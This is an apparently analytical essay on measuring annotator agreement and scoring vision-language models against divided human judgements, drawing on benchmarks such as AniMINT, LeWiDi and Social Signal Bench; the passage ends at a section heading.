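In content analysis, a low alpha counts against the procedure. Krippendorff's *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* requires coders to work independently, follow the same written instructions, and have qualifications common enough that others could replace them. If the instructions are good, a new group of coders should produce the same data. When coders disagree, the likely causes are unequal qualifications, unusual prejudices or ambiguous instructions. Krippendorff would prefer to measure accuracy, meaning agreement with a trusted standard, but researchers rarely have one, so the next best evidence is whether other coders can reproduce the data.

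The other reading is that a low alpha reflects real variation in how people interpret a scene. Mushkani argues that when reliability is low for judgements such as comfort or safety, a single label is only a coarse summary of what people think. Residents may disagree about whether a square is inviting because it feels welcoming to some of them and not to others, and better instructions wouldn't change that.

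Researchers who follow the first reading will revise the instructions until alpha rises. They could tell annotators that a shaking window always signals an error, but the labels would then no longer record how viewers interpret a shake. Researchers who follow the second reading will leave the instructions alone, and may end up defending a badly worded question because they mistake the confusion it causes for real differences in interpretation.

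Even on the second reading, the label distribution has to be reproducible. If 60 per cent of one group think a pulsing button means "new feature" and 40 per cent think it means "warning", another group from the same population should split in roughly the same way. Two people chosen at random will disagree about that clip 48 per cent of the time, so a benchmark full of such clips will have a low alpha however stable the percentages are. Researchers can test the stability by dividing the annotators into two random halves and comparing the distributions, but this takes more annotators than most benchmarks have. With AniMINT's ten workers per clip, each half would have five people, and one changed answer would move a label's share by 20 percentage points.

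### Different causes, the same alpha

Alpha can't show which reading is right. The table describes three large invented benchmarks, in which annotators label clips "loading" or "error" and use the two labels equally often.

| | Careless annotators | Misleading clips | Divided viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of disagreement | Each annotator makes a random mistake on 10% of clips | On 36% of clips, half the annotators overlook a detail | 36% of clips have two reasonable readings, each with half the annotators |
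| Raw agreement | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Alpha | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ten answers per clip | About one dissenter on average, on any clip | Most clips unanimous, the rest split about evenly | Most clips unanimous, the rest split about evenly |
| After someone points out the details | Most disagreement disappears | Most disagreement disappears | The split remains |

Careless annotators, misleading clips and viewers who interpret a clip differently would all produce data that fails Krippendorff's test, but only in the first two cases does failure indicate a problem with the data. Collecting more answers per clip would identify the careless annotators. To separate misleading clips from real differences in interpretation, researchers would need to have annotators look again, write down their reasons or discuss their answers.

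Reidsma and Carletta pass on two of Krippendorff's suggested checks that need no new data: calculating reliability for each label separately, and seeing how reliability changes when one annotator is left out. If alpha for AniMINT's experts rose sharply without one of them, that expert was probably applying a different standard, though not necessarily a worse one.

Reidsma and Carletta add a test that takes only the items on which two annotators disagreed and checks whether one person's label helps to predict the other's. If one designer tends to write "Highlight" where the other writes "Guidance", their disagreements have a pattern and aren't just slips. The test can't work with only two labels, because one person's answer on a disputed item always determines the other's. With more labels, it still has to account for the two answers never matching.

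Patterned disagreement is a problem on the first reading of alpha but often useful on the second. Reidsma and Carletta warn that a model can learn a systematic bias as easily as a real regularity, whereas random errors largely cancel out. For a benchmark of interpretation, however, a consistent difference between annotators may be the part most worth keeping. The test can show that the difference is consistent, but a person still has to decide whether it is a bias or a point of view.

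### What AniMINT's 0.78 covers

Liang and colleagues don't report how often the experts agreed before correcting for chance, but their appendices allow an estimate. The appendices list 38 clips with the final label Highlight and 14 with Aesthetic. The percentages in their breakdown of the models' answers imply 45 for Transition, 20 for Demonstration, 26 for Guidance, 42 for Feedback and 115 for Visualization. From these counts, the disagreement expected by chance is about 0.78. Alpha is also 0.78, so the observed disagreement is 22 per cent of the expected disagreement, or about 0.17. Two experts therefore chose the same purpose for about 83 per cent of clips.

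This is an approximation, because alpha depends on the experts' original 900 labels and the counts come from the 300 final ones. It can't overstate the experts' agreement by much. Expected disagreement is highest when all seven purposes are used equally often, and even then the experts would have agreed on about 81 per cent of clips.

The margin of error matters more for the thresholds. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that all three experts agreed on 230 clips, two agreed on 60 and all three disagreed on ten. The 95 per cent range for alpha is then roughly 0.74 to 0.82, so the experts' agreement is clearly above 0.667 but could be on either side of 0.80. That range accounts only for which clips happened to be in the dataset, and three other experts might have agreed more or less often.

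A respectable overall alpha can also hide disagreement about particular categories. Three experts labelling 300 clips produce 900 pairs of labels, and about 155 of those pairs didn't match. If the experts had split two to one on every Highlight and Aesthetic clip, those 52 clips would account for only 104 of the mismatches. Alpha could therefore be 0.78 even if the experts disagreed on every clip in the two categories where the models did worst. On average, the models gave the expected label for 24 per cent of Highlight clips and 16 per cent of Aesthetic ones. Liang and colleagues may be right to read these scores as a weakness in the models, but a separate alpha for each purpose category would show whether the experts also found these clips difficult.

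The alpha of 0.78 covers only the experts' labels, not the crowd workers' 3,000 free-text answers. It would have been the same even if all ten workers had understood a clip differently. AniMINT records ordinary users' interpretations in the free text, so it has no agreement statistic for the target it is best placed to measure.

### Is human agreement a ceiling?

The experts matched each other on about 83 per cent of clips, and the best model matched the final labels on 64 per cent. A model could score higher than 83 per cent, because it can agree with people more than they agree with each other.

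In the careless-annotators example, two people agree on 82 per cent of clips. A model that is always right would match a randomly chosen annotator on 90 per cent, because the two differ only when the annotator is wrong. It would match the majority vote of three annotators on about 97 per cent. When people make random mistakes about matters of fact, their agreement underestimates what a good model can score.

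The claim is also false for interpretation. If a clip splits people 60 to 40, two randomly chosen people agree 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), but a model that gives the more common reading matches a random person 60 per cent of the time. For an 80–20 split, the figures are 68 and 80 per cent. The share of people who give the most common answer is never lower than the probability that two people agree, and that share limits how often a model can match a randomly chosen person.

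Reidsma and Carletta's simulation shows how errors in the reference labels can make a model's score too low or too high. They generated 3,000 items with known labels, corrupted the labels to imitate human coders, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of them. When the coders' errors were random, the network matched the true labels of the remaining items more often than it matched the coders' labels. When the coders overused one label, the network overused it too, and at lower levels of agreement its measured score was higher than its real accuracy. If the input was only weakly related to the true label, this could happen even at a kappa above 0.8. AniMINT's models didn't train on the experts' labels, so their scores would be inflated in this way only if they had picked up a similar bias elsewhere.

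A model can beat human agreement without interpreting images better than people do. One that always gives the most common answer will do so, but a designer would learn nothing from it about the 40 per cent who saw a warning. Mushkani similarly notes that when models match the consensus well on questions where people agree less, the models' answering patterns may simply make their answers less varied than the annotators'. But where most annotators make the same mistake, a correct model will score well below human agreement. If 70 per cent of non-experts call a sidewinder a horned viper, a model that recognises the sidewinder matches only 30 per cent of them.

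### Comparing a model with one more person

The two AniMINT percentages also measure different things, since the 83 per cent compares one expert with another and the 64 per cent compares a model with a label that three experts produced together. The table shows the possible comparisons. Every row except the one that Liang and colleagues reported uses the invented split of 230, 60 and ten clips.

| Comparison | Share of clips that match |
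|---|---|
| One expert with another | 83% |
| One expert with the final label | 91% |
| Best model with the final label | 64% (reported) |
| Best model with one expert | About 58–61% |

The second row assumes that each discussion ended with a label one of the experts had originally chosen. It is biased in the experts' favour, since each of them had a vote on the final label. The last row assumes that the model did equally well on disputed and undisputed clips. On a like-for-like comparison, the best model scores 22 to 25 percentage points below an expert, a wider gap than the 19 points between the two headline figures. Some of the gap may be because the experts saw three example animations for each purpose, while the models' prompt contained only the definitions.

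Holding out one annotator at a time makes the comparison fairer, because neither the model nor the held-out person contributed to the labels they are scored against. The researchers score each annotator against the others, score the model against those same others, and average the results across all annotators. With three annotators, the researchers should count matches with each of the remaining two instead of taking a vote, because two people who disagree can't produce a majority.

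The alternative annotator test (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) uses this idea to decide statistically whether a model could replace a human annotator. Suppose ten people label a clip and the researchers hold one out. Of the other nine, six say "rejected" and three say "still checking". If the model says "rejected" and the held-out person says "still checking", the model wins that clip because it agrees with more of the nine. A tie counts as a win for both. The researchers then test whether the model's share of wins over all the clips is at least close to the person's. They set an allowed shortfall in advance, because a model is cheaper than a person and might be worth using even if it is slightly worse. They repeat the test for each annotator and accept the model if it passes against at least half of them.

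The test doesn't require annotators to agree, so it avoids the question of how high alpha should be. But it rewards conventional answers. If people split six to three on a clip, the model does best by always giving the majority's reading, so it can pass without ever producing the minority's. Passing shows that the model is as good a stand-in as a typical annotator, but it doesn't show that the model can predict how a population of viewers would react.

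AniMINT's experts each labelled 300 clips, enough for such a test, but other researchers can't run it because the public dataset contains only the final purpose labels. Each crowd worker labelled ten clips, too few to test a model against that worker, but an average over all the workers would still be informative. The best model's interpretations scored 3.47 out of 5 for similarity to a summary of the workers' answers, and Liang and colleagues' main results don't include a comparable score for a person. If they had the judge compare each worker's answer with a summary of the other nine, readers would know whether 3.47 is poor or about what a typical user would get.

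### Reliability and scores in Montreal

The Montreal street-scene benchmark has a separate alpha for each question, such as what seating is present or how large the space is. Mushkani plotted these values against the models' average scores and found that models tended to score higher on questions where people agreed more. Mushkani gives no correlation coefficient, so the strength of the trend is unclear.

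Mushkani named two exceptions in the 2025 paper. People agreed relatively well about Economic Activities, such as shops and street vendors, but the models' scores were middling. That suggests the photographs contain evidence that the models missed or that the prompt didn't draw out. The models scored well on Spatial Configuration, which covers whether a space is open or enclosed, although people agreed only moderately. Mushkani suggests that the models rely on strong priors about layout where people hesitate between "open" and "semi-enclosed".

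The question about the size of the space looks like a third exception. It was among those with the lowest or least stable human agreement, yet among the five with the highest model scores, which ranged from 0.39 to 0.47. This may be partly because annotators had only three options besides "Not applicable" (small, medium and large), so random guessing among the three would be right about a third of the time. Alpha corrects for chance but the models' scores don't, so plotting one against the other can make models seem good at a question that is just easy to guess.

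The method itself also produces part of the general trend. When people disagree and only one to three of them label a scene, the consensus label depends heavily on who took part. Any model will then score lower, even one that perceives the scene accurately. Mushkani (2025) concluded that models struggle where people disagree, but lower scores can't establish this, because less reliable consensus labels would also lower them. A better test would score models on low-alpha questions using only scenes that several annotators labelled identically. If the models did badly there too, unreliable labels would be a less likely explanation.

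The alphas are based on little data. With 230 forms for 100 scenes, each question has between 160 and 195 pairs of answers, depending on how the forms were distributed, all from twelve people. A scene with one annotator contributes nothing to alpha but still counts towards the models' scores.

About two-thirds of the questions let annotators choose several options. On these questions, the 2026 paper counts two people as agreeing only if their choices are identical. If one person ticks "benches" and "chairs" and another ticks only "benches", alpha counts this as a complete mismatch, just as if the second had ticked "no seating". The models' scores give partial credit for overlap, so human agreement on these questions looks worse than it would under the rule Mushkani applied to the models. The 2025 paper describes a measure for these questions that is closer to that rule, the average overlap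 between pairs of annotators. Plotting that measure against the models' scores would show whether the trend depends on the stricter rule.

### Splitting a benchmark at 0.667

Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, used Krippendorff's lower threshold of 0.667 to divide a benchmark's questions into two groups. Annotators had answered five yes-or-no questions about 300 TikTok posts connected with the 2024 state election in Saxony, all of which TikTok had removed. Alpha was above the threshold for two questions, whether a post was political (0.81) and whether it concerned Saxony (0.74), and for these they scored the models against a majority vote. For the other three, they compared the share of annotators who said "yes" with the share of "yes" answers over five runs of each model. One of their measures, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the two shares,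 so lower is better.

They report that larger models tended to do best where people agreed, but often did worse than medium-sized ones where people disagreed. The table shows the Brier scores for the medium and largest models in the two families they tested, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 VL. The numbers in the model names are parameter counts in billions.

| Question | Alpha | Gemma 12B | Gemma 27B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 72B |
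|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the post intolerant? | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Is it mainly there to entertain? | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Does it encourage reflection? | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The evidence is more mixed than the summary suggests. Intolerance was the only question on which the medium model was clearly better in both families. The largest models were slightly ahead on the question with the lowest alpha, where the medium models' advantage should be greatest if disagreement causes it. Gemma's medium model also did at least as well as the largest one on the two questions where people agreed, so its advantage isn't limited to questions where people disagreed.

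The models also weren't particularly good at predicting how people would split. Predicting a 50 per cent chance of "yes" for every post would never be off by more than 0.5 from the share of annotators who said "yes", so the Brier score couldn't be worse than 0.25. Half the scores in the table are worse than that, including all four for entertainment.

Switching measures may also have changed the models' ranking. A model that gives the same answer in all five runs loses nothing under a majority vote, but the Brier score penalises it heavily whenever annotators are divided. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions makes them overconfident, which fits this pattern. Scoring all five questions with both measures would show whether the ranking changed because annotators disagreed or because the measure changed.

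Any cut-off between 0.55 and 0.74 would have produced the same two groups. A cut-off of 0.80 would have moved the Saxony question into the disagreement group, and Krippendorff's reasons for the two thresholds don't favour either one for this purpose. His thresholds help researchers decide whether data is good enough to support a conclusion. Ruiz and colleagues needed to find the content that divides people, and an alpha for a whole question is too coarse for that. On a yes-or-no question, expected disagreement can't be much above one-half, so even on the most disputed question, with an alpha of 0.38, two annotators agreed on at least about 69 per cent of posts. Sorting individual posts by how their annotators split would isolate the disputed ones, provided that each post had enough annotators to distinguish a real division from one stray answer.

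## Scoring a model against many human answers

Suppose researchers ask ten people what a clip means. Six write "error", two write "loading" and two write "I don't know". The researchers then ask three VLMs the same question many times. The first always answers "error", the second always answers "I don't know", and the third gives the three answers in the same proportions as the people. The scoring rule determines whether the first or the third model is better.

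The formulas for five common rules are below. For each possible answer, *h* is the share of people who gave it and *p* is its share of the model's replies. Σ means the sum over all possible answers.

- Accuracy against the vote is the share of the model's replies that match the majority label.
- The VQA rule, from the image-question dataset of that name, gives each reply min(*n*/3, 1) points, where *n* is the number of people who gave the same answer.
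- Cross-entropy is −Σ *h* log₂ *p*.
- Total variation distance is ½ Σ |*h* − *p*|.
- Jensen–Shannon divergence is ½ Σ *h* log₂(*h*/*m*) + ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*), where *m* is the average of *h* and *p*.

Higher is better for the first two rules, and lower is better for the other three.

| Model | Accuracy | VQA rule | Cross-entropy | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "error" | 1.0 | 1.0 | Infinite | 0.4 | 0.24 |
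| Always "I don't know" | 0 | 0.67 | Infinite | 0.8 | 0.61 |
| Human proportions | 0.6 | 0.87 | 1.37 | 0 | 0 |

The model that always answers "error" scores better on accuracy and the VQA rule, and the model that answers in human proportions scores better on the other measures. Total variation is the easiest distance to interpret. A value of 0.4 means that 40 per cent of the model's replies would have to change for its proportions to match people's.

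*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) uses a different definition of accuracy, counting a model as accurate if its top prediction matches the most common human label. The third model's top prediction is "error", so under that definition it scores 1.0 instead of 0.6, the same as the first model.

The VQA rule gives full marks to any answer that at least three people gave, so a benchmark can accept several readings of one clip. It also lets a model earn full marks without using the clip, by answering "I don't know", if at least three people gave that answer. For example, if four people write "rejected", three write "still checking" and three write "I don't know", all three answers earn full marks.

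Another measure, entropy correlation, tests whether a model is unsure about the clips that divide people. Entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, is zero when all the answers are the same and highest when they are evenly split. Researchers calculate it for the people and for the model on each clip, then correlate the two across many clips. The measure ignores what the answers were. People's entropy on the example clip is 1.37 bits. A model that answered "I don't know" 60 per cent of the time and gave the other two answers 20 per cent each would have the same entropy, although people answered "I don't know" much less often.

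### Which distances behave well

Plank lists cross-entropy among the measures that researchers first proposed for comparing a model with a label distribution. It is infinite if the model never gives an answer that at least one person gave. Its best possible value is 1.37 for the example clip but 0 for a clip on which everyone agreed, so a benchmark with more disagreement produces a worse average even for a perfect model. Subtracting the entropy of the human answers gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match on any clip but can still be infinite.

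Cross-entropy is also very sensitive to small probabilities. Suppose one model answers "error" 98 per cent of the time and gives the other two answers 1 per cent each. A second answers "I don't know" 60 per cent of the time and gives the other two 20 per cent each. Their total variation distances from the human answers are almost equal, at 0.38 and 0.40. Their cross-entropies are 2.68 and 2.00, so the second model scores clearly better even though it usually answers "I don't know".

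The organisers of Learning with Disagreements, a competition in which teams predict how annotators will label the same data, have stopped scoring with cross-entropy. In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) explain that earlier work had found its behaviour counterintuitive. For unordered labels, they replaced it with Manhattan distance, which is twice total variation distance. After running the competition, they judged the new measures intuitive and robust, but they did not base this on an experiment. They also cite a warning that the measures may not compare models fairly when there are more than two labels. The competition's four datasets were all text.

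For ratings on a scale, Leonardelli and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance. It multiplies each share of the model's answers that must move to match the annotators' answers by how far it must move, then adds the results. Suppose half the annotators rate an air mattress's deflation as 2 out of 5 and the other half as 3. A model that always answers 4 has a Wasserstein distance of 1.5, and one that always answers 5 has a distance of 2.5. Total variation is 1 for both, because neither model gives an answer that any annotator gave. The largest possible Wasserstein distance depends on the length of the scale, so they caution against comparing scores across datasets.

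The competition also had annotators who gave more than one label, as a worker does in free text by writing "an error, or maybe it's still loading". The organisers treated each label as a separate yes-or-no question and averaged the distances, so a model that predicts one of the two readings gets part of the credit.

Total variation has its own fault when few people label each item, because it rewards models for ignoring small minorities even though the score is meant to preserve disagreement. Suppose 95 per cent of users take a clip as an error and 5 per cent as loading, and ten annotators are drawn from those users. A model that correctly predicts 95 and 5 per cent will be 0.060 from the annotators' answers on average. A model that predicts 100 per cent "error" will be only 0.050 away, because most groups of ten contain no more than one person who says "loading". With three annotators, the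 same thing happens when users split 80 and 20 per cent. Cross-entropy and the Brier score, which squares the gaps, avoid this fault because, on average, both give the best score to a model that predicts the true shares.

No single measure avoids all these problems, so it makes sense to report total variation for readability and the Brier score as a check. Researchers should also avoid judging a model only by the quantity it was trained on. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation* compares models trained on label distributions with models trained on single labels. The models trained on distributions learned to minimise one of the paper's measures, so its main comparison uses entropy correlation and a version of the Brier score instead. In the 2025 competition, one team trained its system to minimise the Manhattan distance and tied for first place on the dataset it entered. The rules allowed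 this, but it makes the ranking a weaker guide to how the system would do on another measure.

The competition's scores also show how hard it is to predict a split. In the largest dataset, about five annotators judged whether each social media reply was ironic. Always predicting the most frequent distribution gave an average Manhattan distance of 0.518, and the best system reached 0.422. With two labels, this means the predicted share of "ironic" was off by about 26 and 21 percentage points. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable with so few annotators. If the whole population would split 70 to 30 on an item, the split among five annotators would differ from that by 17 points on average, so even a perfect prediction of the population's split would appear wrong by that much.

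### Choosing a score for the use

An AI agent can take only one action, so the model that always says "error" suits it better. A model that answered in human proportions would wait for a page to load in a fifth of cases and give up in another fifth. Accuracy is the right measure for an agent, provided the majority label is correct.

A designer needs the distribution of users' answers, ideally in one statement that about six users in ten will see an error, two will think the app is loading and two won't know. If the model gives one answer at a time, the designer has to ask the same question many times to learn this. Total variation is 0 in both cases if the proportions match the human answers, because it compares only proportions. Researchers therefore need to say how they got the distribution, and there are four main ways to do so.

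The way to get a distribution of answers from a model that takes the least computation is to read the probability it assigns to each option. Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities. Where they are available, they show how likely the model is to give each answer, which isn't necessarily its estimate of what other people would say.

Repeating the question and counting the replies works with any model, but the result depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the replies are. The setting raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A model that answers "error" 90 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and gives each of the other two answers 5 per cent of the time, will answer "error" about 68 per cent of the time at a temperature of 2. Its distance from the people's answers in the example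 falls from 0.30 to 0.08, although the model itself hasn't changed. Researchers should fix the temperature before they score the model, or choose it using clips that they leave out of the final result.

A third way is to ask the model to estimate the shares directly. The system in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) predicted several distributions for each item, and the team measured the distances between them. Leonardelli and colleagues report that averaging the predictions reliably improved the results, but trying to pick the best one did not.

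The fourth way is to predict what each annotator will say and then add up the predictions. The top three systems in the competition all did this. One gave a language model ten of an annotator's earlier labels as examples, then asked how that person would label a new item. These examples helped the language models much more than the annotator's age, gender or nationality did, although one team with a smaller model found nationality and ethnicity useful.

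This approach needs annotators who have each labelled many items. In the irony dataset each person had given about 186 labels on average, and in two others the same four people had labelled nearly everything. AniMINT's crowd workers described only ten clips each, so a team that used ten as examples would have none left for testing. Even in the irony dataset, the best system got only 71 per cent of the individual labels right, compared with 68 per cent for always choosing the most frequent label. All the annotators in the competition's test data had also appeared in its training data, so the results don't show whether a system could predict the answers of someone new.

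### AniMINT's scores for interpretation

AniMINT's crowd workers wrote free text, so none of these formulas applies directly. Instead, GPT-5-mini rated each VLM's interpretation from 0 to 5 for similarity to the workers' answers. A 5 means the two texts are equivalent or one fully contains the other, a 3 means they share the gist but differ in key details, and a 0 means they are unrelated or contradictory.

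In their main results, Liang and colleagues compared the interpretations with GPT-5's summaries. They also had the judge compare each interpretation with the ten replies one at a time, and averaged the scores.

| Model | Against the summary | Against individual replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3 | 3.47 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5 | 3.44 | 2.76 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 3.40 | 2.71 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.39 | 2.76 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.31 | 2.74 |
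| GLM-4.5V | 2.71 | 2.29 |

The table shows the top five models and the lowest-scoring one. Liang and colleagues say that the two methods rank the models similarly. This is broadly true, since the same five models lead under both and the other four come in the same order. But GPT-o3 falls from first to fourth, and GPT-5-mini, which was also the judge, rises from fourth to joint first. The top five are within 0.05 points of each other on individual replies, so their order on that measure means very little.

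The choice matters more for conclusions about VLMs in general. Most of the models average above 3 against the summaries, so Liang and colleagues conclude that the models capture the gist of an animation. Against individual replies, none of the nine reaches 3, which on the same rubric would put them between sharing the gist and having only some overlap with key differences.

A summary aggregates answers, so it can remove disagreement much as a vote does. For the clip with six "error" replies, GPT-5 might write that the animation signals an error, or it might add that some people thought the app was loading and others couldn't tell. Liang and colleagues don't report how often the summaries mention such divisions, but they say that a summary may lose details and that comparisons with individuals are vulnerable to variations in annotation quality, such as short or unclear replies. They chose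 to keep those replies as evidence of ambiguity, but a summary may leave the non-answers out.

Comparing a model's answer with each human reply keeps the "I don't know" replies, but the rubric has no rule for scoring them. Suppose the judge gives 5 when two replies have the same meaning, 1 when they give different meanings for the same clip, and 0 when one gives a meaning and the other is "I don't know". If the summary said only that the animation signals an error, the scores for the example clip would be as follows.

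| Model's reply | Average against the ten replies | Against the summary |
|---|---|---|
| "There was an error" | 3.2 | 5 |
| "The app is loading" | 1.6 | 1 |
| "I can't tell what it means" | 1.0 | 0 |

Four of the ten people didn't share the most common interpretation of this clip, so no single interpretation can average more than 3.2. Disagreement among the workers, rather than mistakes by GPT-o3, may therefore explain part of the difference between 3.47 and 2.73. Another judge might also give 1 instead of 0 when it compares a meaning with "I don't know", because both concern the same animation, and the rubric doesn't rule this out.

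The rubric is least clear about how to score the reply that would describe people best. A model might write that most users will see an error, but some will think the app is loading and others won't know. This reply contains every worker's answer, which suggests a 5, but also contradicts each worker who was sure of one meaning. If the summary mentioned only an error, the judge might mark the model down for adding details that the workers' answers support.

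Here too, the lack of a human score on the same scale means readers can't use the 2.73 to check the abstract's claim of substantial gaps relative to human performance. Comparing every worker's reply with the other nine for the same clip would take 13,500 judgements, half as many as comparing each of nine VLMs with the 3,000 replies.

A better score would compare several of the model's replies with the ten human ones. The Wasserstein distance would work because it needs only a distance between any two answers, which the judge's similarity ratings could supply. The researchers would collect ten replies from the model, pair each with a different worker's reply so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and average the ratings. On the example clip, a model that wrote "error" ten times would match six workers, while one that gave each reading as often as the workers did, plus two non-answers,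 would match all ten. The rubric would still need a rule for "I don't know", and the simplest is that non-answers match only each other.

### Weighting answers by the evidence for them

*Social Signal Bench*, released in November 2026, tests whether AI models can recognise signals such as hesitation, interest and scepticism in recordings of conversations (Ravi, Bargum and colleagues, 2026). At least three trained raters marked when each signal occurred and how confident they were. The benchmark includes every signal they marked, even if only one rater marked it, unless an expert rejected it when reviewing the most isolated labels. Each included signal has a weight.

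Low, medium and high confidence count as 0.33, 0.66 and 1. If *n* raters mark a signal at the same moment with an average confidence of *a*, the evidence for it is 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ. The signal's weight for the whole clip is the average of this figure over the time when raters marked it. For a clip with three raters, the table compares this weight with the share of raters in a label distribution.

| Who marked the signal | Evidence weight | Share of raters |
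|---|---|---|
| One rater, high confidence | 1.00 | 33% |
| One rater, medium confidence | 0.66 | 33% |
| Two raters, low confidence | 0.55 | 67% |
| Three raters, low confidence | 0.70 | 100% |
| Three raters, medium confidence | 0.96 | 100% |

One confident rater outweighs three hesitant ones who agree. Ravi and colleagues acknowledge that the weight measures the amount of evidence and not agreement, since raters who saw no signal don't reduce it. This is reasonable if signals are easy to miss, as when one eye specialist notices a tiny lesion that two others overlooked. It is less convincing if the confident rater has misread the speaker, because the other raters cannot lower the weight.

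The weights are used in a version of the F1 score, which penalises a model both for labels it misses and for labels it wrongly adds. In the paper's example, a clip's reference contains uncertainty with a weight of 0.9 and hesitation with a weight of 0.6. A model that names only hesitation gets 0.6 credit. Its score is twice that credit divided by the sum of the reference's total weight (1.5) and the weight of the labels the model matched (0.6), which is 1.2/2.1, or 0.57. An extra label that matches nothing would add 1 to the denominator, however unsure the raters were about the clip.

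A model also gets partial credit for naming a related signal. Confusion is in the same group as uncertainty, so it earns 0.66 of the credit. A model that answers "confusion" and "hesitation" scores 0.80, more than a model that answers only "hesitation". The ordinary F1 score reverses the order, giving 0.50 to the first model and 0.67 to the second. A benchmark of interpretation like AniMINT could also give partial credit, since choosing Guidance for a Highlight clip is presumably a smaller mistake than choosing Transition. But somebody has to decide which labels are close. Ravi and colleagues set their values by hand and have not yet checked them against people's judgements.

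The evidence weights made little difference in practice. When Ravi and colleagues set them all to 1, the best video model stayed at 44.0 points out of 100 and the others gained up to 2.1. Only four models changed places, and their scores had been within about half a point of each other. The design may be more useful for letting raters who are torn between two signals mark both with low confidence, which records their doubt more precisely than "I don't know" would. A blank can still mean either that the rater saw no signal or that they couldn't tell, since raters were told that a false label was worse than a gap.

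Unlike AniMINT, the benchmark reports how well people do on its own scale. Five trained raters each labelled the same 313 video clips, and their average score was 38.9. The best general-purpose model scored 40.9 on the full test set, which would look poor without the human score for comparison. The comparison is rough, because these five raters saw fewer clips than the models and, like the models, didn't see the surrounding conversation that the original raters had used.

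Ravi and colleagues also found that giving one fixed answer to every clip would have scored 39.1 on those 313 clips, slightly more than the trained raters. They chose that answer by looking at the test labels, which a real system could not do. Even so, a score of about 39 is weak evidence that anyone, human or model, has perceived a signal. AniMINT would benefit from the same check. A researcher could give the judge one vague sentence for all 300 clips, such as "the animation tells the user that something has changed", and see how close its score came to 2.73.

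### How many annotators are enough

A clip in AniMINT may puzzle many users even if none of its ten replies is "I don't know". If a share *r* of all users would give that answer, the chance that none of ten does is (1 − *r*)¹⁰. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 26 per cent, so ten replies without an "I don't know" can't rule out any lower rate at the usual 95 per cent level. If three of the ten replies are "I don't know", the 95 per cent confidence interval for *r* runs from about 7 to 65 per cent.

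Ten replies per clip are much better for describing the benchmark as a whole than for describing a single clip. If 5 per cent of AniMINT's 3,000 replies were non-answers, the margin of error would be less than one percentage point, although it would be somewhat larger if some workers or clips accounted for several non-answers each. The dataset can therefore show how often people were confused, but it can't reliably show which clips confused them.

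The table shows four ways to divide 3,000 replies between clips and people. The third column gives the highest rate of non-answers that remains plausible for a clip when none of its replies is a non-answer. The fourth gives the average total variation distance between the annotators' answers and a model that exactly predicts the distribution of answers in the whole population, for clips that split people 60, 20 and 20 per cent. The last column gives the margin of error for a model with 64 per cent accuracy.

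| People per clip | Clips | Non-answer rate not ruled out | Distance for a perfect model | Margin for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 63% | 0.32 | ±3 points |
| 10 | 300 | 26% | 0.16 | ±5 points |
| 30 | 100 | 10% | 0.09 | ±9 points |
| 100 | 30 | 3% | 0.05 | ±17 points |

A model that always gives the most common answer has an average distance of 0.40 in every row. With three people per clip, it looks only slightly worse than a model with perfect knowledge of the population. With 100 people per clip, it looks eight times worse, but 30 clips are too few to represent the range of animations that users see.

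Two studies reach apparently opposite conclusions about whether to spend an annotation budget on more items or on more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) tested whether repeating a human evaluation would rank the competing systems in the same order. Rankings were more stable with one rating for each of *n* documents than with two ratings for each of *n*/2, so it recommends rating more items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated the answers of a large pool of raters and two AI models, based on seven real datasets. It found that using fewer items with more answers each could make a comparison of the two models more reproducible, even with fewer answers in total.

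Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) largely explain the difference in *Forest vs Tree*. The best balance between the number of items and the number of people per item depends on the measure, and measures sensitive to the full distribution of answers do better with more people per item. For every dataset they tested, 1,000 answers or fewer were enough on at least one measure, and the smallest sufficient total almost always involved more than ten people per item. AniMINT has three times as many replies in total but only ten per clip. Its replies are also free text, which probably requires more people than fixed labels do, because a rare interpretation can't be counted until someone gives it.

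When a score is an average, such as accuracy, one annotator's unusual answer can make the model look worse and another's can make it look better. Over many clips these errors mostly cancel out. The larger uncertainty comes from which clips happened to be in the benchmark, so adding clips helps more than adding annotators per clip. A distance can't be negative, so random differences between the annotators and the population tend to make a good prediction look worse. Adding clips doesn't remove this effect. If AniMINT had 3,000 clips like these with ten replies each, a perfect model would still be 0.16 away.

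Researchers could report the expected distance for a perfect model beside the scores, or estimate it by comparing two random groups of annotators. Two groups of ten drawn from the same population would be about 0.23 apart on the example clip, so a model that scored 0.23 with ten sampled replies would match the annotators as well as another ten people would.

A benchmark doesn't need the same number of annotators for every clip. Liang and colleagues could keep their 300 clips and recruit another 50 people for each of 30 clips. Paying workers AniMINT's rate of 30 cents a reply would take 450 dollars. If a clip had no non-answers, the highest plausible rate of confusion would fall from 26 per cent with ten replies to about 5 per cent with 60. The 30 clips should be chosen at random, not for having the most disagreement, because ten people may have missed something in the unanimous clips.

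## Whether models hesitate where people do

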